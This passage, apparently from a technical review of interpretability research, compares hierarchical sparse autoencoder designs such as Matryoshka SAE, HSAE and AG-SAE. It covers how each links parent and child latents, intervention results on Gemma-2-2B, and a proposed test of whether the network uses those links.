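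*HSAE.* Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs of increasing size on the same activations. (The name differs from Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE only by the hyphen.) Each latent's parent is the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction, except that the 20% with the poorest matches get no parent. For a parent with strength z_p and direction d_p, training adds the penalty

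‖z_p d_p − Σ_c z_c d_c‖²

where the sum runs over its children. The parent's contribution should therefore equal the sum of its children's. Suppose that apples and bananas are equally common, never occur together, and have child contributions v + 0.5r_apple and v + 0.5r_banana. The best single parent contribution is then v + 0.25r_apple + 0.25r_banana, which has a cosine of 0.95 with the apple direction. Injecting parent and child would have nearly equal effects, as in Pythia, because of the training loss. The penalty has a weight of only 0.01, so real pairs may be less similar.

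*AG-SAE.* The adaptive graph SAE by Shen and colleagues lets a latent have up to three parents, or none. It scores a candidate set P of parents by how closely their joint contribution matches the child's when the child is active:

S = 1 − (average of ‖z_c d_c − Σ_p z_p d_p‖²) / (average of ‖z_c d_c‖²)

If the child contributes v + 0.5r_apple and its only parent contributes v, the score is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. A set of parents is eligible only if it scores at least 0.001 higher than each of its subsets and every other candidate set of the same size. All its members must be active together on at least 40% of the child's activations, and the child must improve the reconstruction over the parents alone. Training then favours the selected links, and the procedure selects links again from the updated dictionary.

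In Gemma-2-2B, 7,091 of 30,720 latents have parents, and 1,670 of those have more than one. For example, a latent for appellants in lawsuits has three parents, which represent appellate language, the words "appeal" and "appellant", and parties to litigation. The three parents fire together on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fires, and on only six other tokens out of 4.9 million. More than 99% of links join latents from different dictionaries.

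### Concept removal and steering

The table shows the main evidence for each hierarchy and the interventions published with it.

| Dictionary | Evidence for the hierarchy | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Activations, probes and examples | Concept removal, scored by trained classifiers |
| H-SAE | Activations and examples | One example of adding a top-level latent |
| HSAE | Co-activation and a language model's judgements | Benchmarks for concept removal and attribute editing |
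| Tree SAE | Activations, probes and examples | Only replacing the activation with the whole reconstruction |
| AG-SAE | Predictions on new activations and a language model's judgements | Adding and ablating first-letter latents |

Matryoshka SAEs beat six other designs on two tests of concept removal. In the first, the researchers train a classifier on biased data in which, for example, nurses are always women. They then ablate the latents that encode gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. In the second, they ablate the latents for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. However, both tests measure the effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, not on later layers of Gemma.

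Later layers do affect the result when researchers replace the activation with the SAE's whole reconstruction. With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE explains 70% of the variance and a comparable flat SAE explains 72%. When more latents are active, however, Gemma predicts text about equally well from either reconstruction. The extra variance that the Matryoshka SAE loses may have little effect on later layers, but this comparison tests the whole dictionary at once rather than individual parent-child pairs.

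Luo and colleagues compared HSAE with flat SAEs at four dictionary sizes on two intervention benchmarks: a gender-and-profession test and RAVEL, Huang and colleagues' test of attribute edits. HSAE scored higher in one of the eight comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in six, mostly by small margins. In the largest dictionary, for example, HSAE scored 0.654 on RAVEL and the flat SAE scored 0.661. Building in a hierarchy therefore did not make edits to latents more precise.

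The evidence for HSAE's links comes from observation rather than intervention. Its parents and children fire together more consistently than pairs matched afterwards between independently trained SAEs, and a language model more often judges them to be broad and narrow versions of the same concept. Part of the agreement in firing arises because the loss rewards it. When Luo and colleagues removed the parent–children penalty, their measure of mismatch between parent and child activity rose from 21.3 to 29.7.

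Cao and colleagues tested links between parent and child features by training a linear probe to detect when the child feature fires. A pair passed if the parent and child directions were both among the five decoder directions closest to the probe. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs, but the test does not involve any later layer.

Muchane and colleagues show families of latents, such as a *marriage* latent with sub-latents for divorce and engagement. They also find that a sentence and its translation activate more similar latents in H-SAE than in a flat SAE. In their one example of an edit, adding a top-level latent for news outlets to the residual stream promotes "Forbes", "Bloomberg" and "CNN". A parent direction should have this kind of shared effect, but they don't edit the latent's children in this example.

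A sixth design edits groups of latents together. In *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, so each latent in the second represents a group of latents in the first. They report that interventions on these groups steer the outputs of models that process images and text. But because the second SAE learns only from decoder directions, it tends to group latents whose directions overlap. Such latents would often affect the output in similar ways even if the network did not use the group as a unit.

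### AG-SAE's first-letter latents

Shen and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled interventions, returning to the first-letter task. For each of the 26 letters, they used probes on training data to pick the leading latent in AG-SAE and in the flat SAEs. They then edited the layer 13 activation of Gemma-2-2B at the queried word in 416 new prompts. For each letter, they ablated the latent on eight words that start with that letter and added it on eight that do not.

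Ablation subtracted the latent's contribution on that word. Addition used the latent's direction multiplied by its median strength on training words with the letter. The outcome measure was the letter's logit minus the mean logit of the other 25 letters, the same margin that Chanin and colleagues used.

| Edit | Flat SAEs | AG-SAE | Letters with a larger effect in AG-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, fall in margin | 3.23 | 3.91 | 21 of 26 |
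| Addition, rise in margin | 4.22 | 4.79 | 24 of 26 |

For 21 letters, AG-SAE had the larger effect in both directions. As controls, Shen and colleagues made edits along random directions and latents for unrelated letters, matching the length of the real edit on each prompt. These controls changed the margin by at most 0.14 on average. Unlike the Pythia experiment, this one includes length-matched controls for removal as well as addition, and it provides strong evidence that the selected latents affect the letter specifically.

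AG-SAE's gain comes mostly from the leading latent for each letter. When Shen and colleagues ablated more latents per letter, AG-SAE's advantage per active latent fell from 21.0% with one latent to 5.1% with two and below 3% after that. The flat SAEs therefore contain similar letter information but spread it over more latents.

Longer training might also have made the latents stronger. To check this, Shen and colleagues took one partly trained checkpoint and continued training it in three ways, each for 40,000 steps on the same data. They tracked 13 latents that they had chosen before seeing the outcomes. For each latent, they subtracted the effect of the random control, computed the change since the checkpoint separately for addition and ablation, and kept the smaller change. A positive value means both effects grew.

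| Continued training | Mean change in logits | 95% interval | Latents that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AG-SAE procedure | +0.867 | 0.298 to 1.506 | 10 of 13 |
| Ordinary SAE training | −0.215 | −0.597 to 0.184 | 3 of 13 |
| Ordinary training with free decoder lengths | −0.160 | −0.546 to 0.235 | 5 of 13 |

The gain comes from the AG-SAE procedure, not from additional training or longer decoder vectors. The procedure combines a loss based on the links, a step that moves parent content out of child latents, and a step that adds new latents, but the comparison does not identify which part produces the gain.

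### Stronger latents and unused links

Every comparison used the same frozen network, Gemma-2-2B, so its later layers processed the activation in the same way whether the edit came from AG-SAE or a flat SAE. The increase from 3.23 to 3.91 logits therefore reflects how the dictionaries divide up the activation and cannot show that the network uses a hierarchy.

Moving parent content out of child latents could produce this increase by itself. In the earlier fruit example, doing so raised the effect of ablating the parent latent from 1 to 2.6 without changing the network or the activation. Shen and colleagues made the same change once to an already trained SAE. Their main absorption score fell from 42.08% to 28.11%, while the variance explained changed by only 0.00004.

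The leading latents in AG-SAE and the flat SAEs were active equally often, on 85.1% of the relevant words, so the gain does not come from firing on more words. It could come from stronger activation or from a direction that has more effect on the later layers. Injecting both latents' directions at the same length would distinguish these explanations.

The experiment also did not use the graph. Shen and colleagues used probes to select the latents, so a selected latent might have no children, and they did not edit a child and its parent together. A network could respond strongly to *starts with S* and to *short* even if no later component depends on the relation between them.

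A fourth training branch would show whether the correct links contribute to the gain. It would follow the full AG-SAE procedure but give each child the parents of another child from the same dictionary, with a similar firing rate and the same number of parents. If the first-letter latents became equally strong, the gain would not depend on the correct links. If they were weaker, the correct links would help train a better dictionary, but this would not show that Gemma's computation uses them.

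### Comparing imposed and post-hoc links

Shen and colleagues also scored the links themselves. Each link had to pass three tests on new data:

- *Prediction:* the parents' contributions predict the child's contribution better than any subset of the parents or any evaluated alternative set of the same size.
- *Non-redundancy:* the child improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.
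- *Meaning:* a language model that reads descriptions of the latents, and for single-parent links also sample texts, judges the child to be a special case of its parent or parents.

The first three columns of figures cover links with a single parent. The last column gives the share of all sampled links that pass every test, including links with several parents where the method allows them. All figures are percentages.

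| Dictionary | Links | Prediction | Non-redundancy | Meaning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | Imposed | 99.75 | 97.00 | 76.88 | 69.56 |
| HSAE | Imposed | 92.88 | 92.13 | 56.88 | 51.13 |
| Flat SAEs | Post-hoc | 71.50 | 75.50 | 69.13 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka SAE | Post-hoc | 60.38 | 66.25 | 30.38 | 25.44 |
| Tree SAE | Imposed | 24.63 | 24.13 | 23.25 | 18.75 |

Imposing links during training does not reliably improve them. Tree SAE has the lowest joint score, and links inferred from flat SAEs pass the meaning test more often than HSAE's. AG-SAE's lead over HSAE is larger than the last column shows, because HSAE has only single-parent links, and AG-SAE's joint score on single-parent links alone works out to about 74%.

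The prediction test resembles AG-SAE's own rule for selecting links, including the required margin of 0.001. AG-SAE's 99.75% therefore shows that its links still pass on new text, but the other methods did not select their links by this rule. An ideal pair can also fail the test. If a parent latent contributes v and its child contributes only the perpendicular residual r_apple, the parent cannot predict any of the child's contribution. This could put additive designs such as Tree SAE at a disadvantage, although Tree SAE also did poorly on the other two tests.

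Most of AG-SAE's improvement on multi-parent links comes from choosing better links, not from retraining the dictionary. On one fixed dictionary, 31.68% of such links passed both the prediction and non-redundancy tests when parents were chosen one at a time, and 64.25% passed when whole sets of parents were compared. Retraining the dictionary added another 5.38 percentage points. A good post-hoc method can therefore find many of these links in a dictionary trained without them.

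The three tests measure prediction, redundancy and meaning. None of them involves Gemma's later layers, so they don't show whether the network uses the links. AG-SAE's recovery of the correct parents of all 24 features in toy data doesn't show this either, because Shen and colleagues generated those data from a known graph, with no network downstream.

### Parents that are narrower than their children

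Results from image models suggest that an imposed tree can also put parents and children in the wrong order. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (June 2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. They scored how specific each latent is by the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to strong activations. A parent should score lower than its child. In H-SAE, almost no pairs were in this order, compared with the half expected from random scores.

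By this measure, H-SAE's parents are usually more specific than their children. But a latent that fires on unrelated images also counts as general, and some of the children had no clear interpretation, so the result need not mean that *apple* is above *fruit*. The H-SAE in this study was also small, with 361 top-level latents, compared with thousands in Muchane and colleagues' text models. Still, its architecture guarantees that a child fires only with its parent, and that did not produce a sensible order.

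A flat SAE did better on this point. Grandien and colleagues inferred links from how its latents fired on CLIP activations. The resulting graph included about a third of the latents and mostly placed broader ones above narrower ones. Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries, the type described above, scored close to chance. A variant that instead nests the number of active latents produced deeper graphs, in which parents and children fired together more often.

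Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent latent stays active but weakens as its child strengthens. Their evidence includes a low correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child. In some families the correlation is negative, which does show weakening, but a correlation near zero shows only that the two strengths are unrelated.

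Because of this weakening, ablating the same parent latent can have very different effects on different inputs. Suppose every picture of fruit contains one unit of the fruit direction. If a weakly active apple latent carries 0.3 of it and a strongly active one carries 0.8, zeroing the fruit latent removes the remaining 0.7 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The network may treat both pictures alike, but the fruit latent would seem to matter less when the apple latent is strongly active. The gates in H-SAE and Tree SAE don't prevent this, because they only require the parent to be active, however weakly.

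The study contains no interventions, and two of its three settings would not allow an informative one. The CLIP and DINOv2 activations are final image embeddings, so those encoders have no later layers that could respond to an edit. In Gemma-4, the SAEs were trained at layer 26 of 35, so the remaining layers could respond to one.

### Testing a learned link

A direct test would compare a parent's true children with false children that resemble them. Shen and colleagues scored 800 single-parent links from each dictionary, and a sample of that size would also suit an intervention.

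1. For each link, find a false child: a latent that the dictionary does not link to the parent but that matches the true child in firing rate, strength, cosine with the parent, and how often it fires with the parent.
2. Compute the child residual for each true and false child.
3. On one half of the texts, find the later latents and output logits that each child residual changes most, and those that the parent changes for all its children.
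4. On the other half, remove the parent direction, the child residual, or both, and compare each edit with the removal of random vectors of the same length. Then inject the same directions into unrelated text.

The first comparison is between the parent's effects on its true and false children. If the parent-child link reflects the network's computation, removing the parent should weaken later responses tied to the true children more than those tied to the false ones. Both groups must have matching cosine similarities to the parent, because a parent direction that overlaps with a child direction will affect that child's outputs in almost any network.

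The second comparison asks whether a later response needs parent and child together. Let y be an output specific to the child. The interaction is

I = (fall in y when the residual is removed, parent present) − (fall in y when the residual is removed, parent absent)

The table gives I for three possible readers of the activation v + 0.5r_apple, where a is the amount of v and b is the amount of r_apple.

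| Reader | Intact | Residual removed | Parent removed | Both removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a + b | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first reader uses the apple residual differently when the fruit component is present. If one component read v and another read r_apple, the network would still treat parent and child as separate variables, as the earlier predictions require, but nothing in it would connect *apple* to *fruit* rather than to some other parent.

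A positive interaction alone does not show that the network uses the hierarchy, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, which can make unrelated edits interact too. The interaction should therefore be larger for true children than for false ones, and the parent should keep its effect on shared outputs such as "fruit" when the residual is absent.

AG-SAE also provides false parents that are hard to tell from the true ones. These come from the parent sets that scored just below the chosen set. For the appellant latent, the chosen set of three parents predicts the latent's contribution with a score of 0.5497. The best alternative set replaces one of those parents and scores 0.4627. Researchers could remove the original parent's direction in one run and its replacement's direction in another, keeping the two edits the same length, and check which edit weakens the appellant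 latent's effect on later layers more.

The right edit depends on the dictionary. In H-SAE and Tree SAE, switching off the parent inside the SAE also switches off its children, so every true parent-child link would appear to matter. Researchers should instead record both contributions first, then subtract only the parent's from the residual stream. In HSAE and AG-SAE, parent and child may carry the same content in separate dictionaries, so subtracting both whole contributions could remove that content twice. Projecting out the parent direction and the child residual avoids this.
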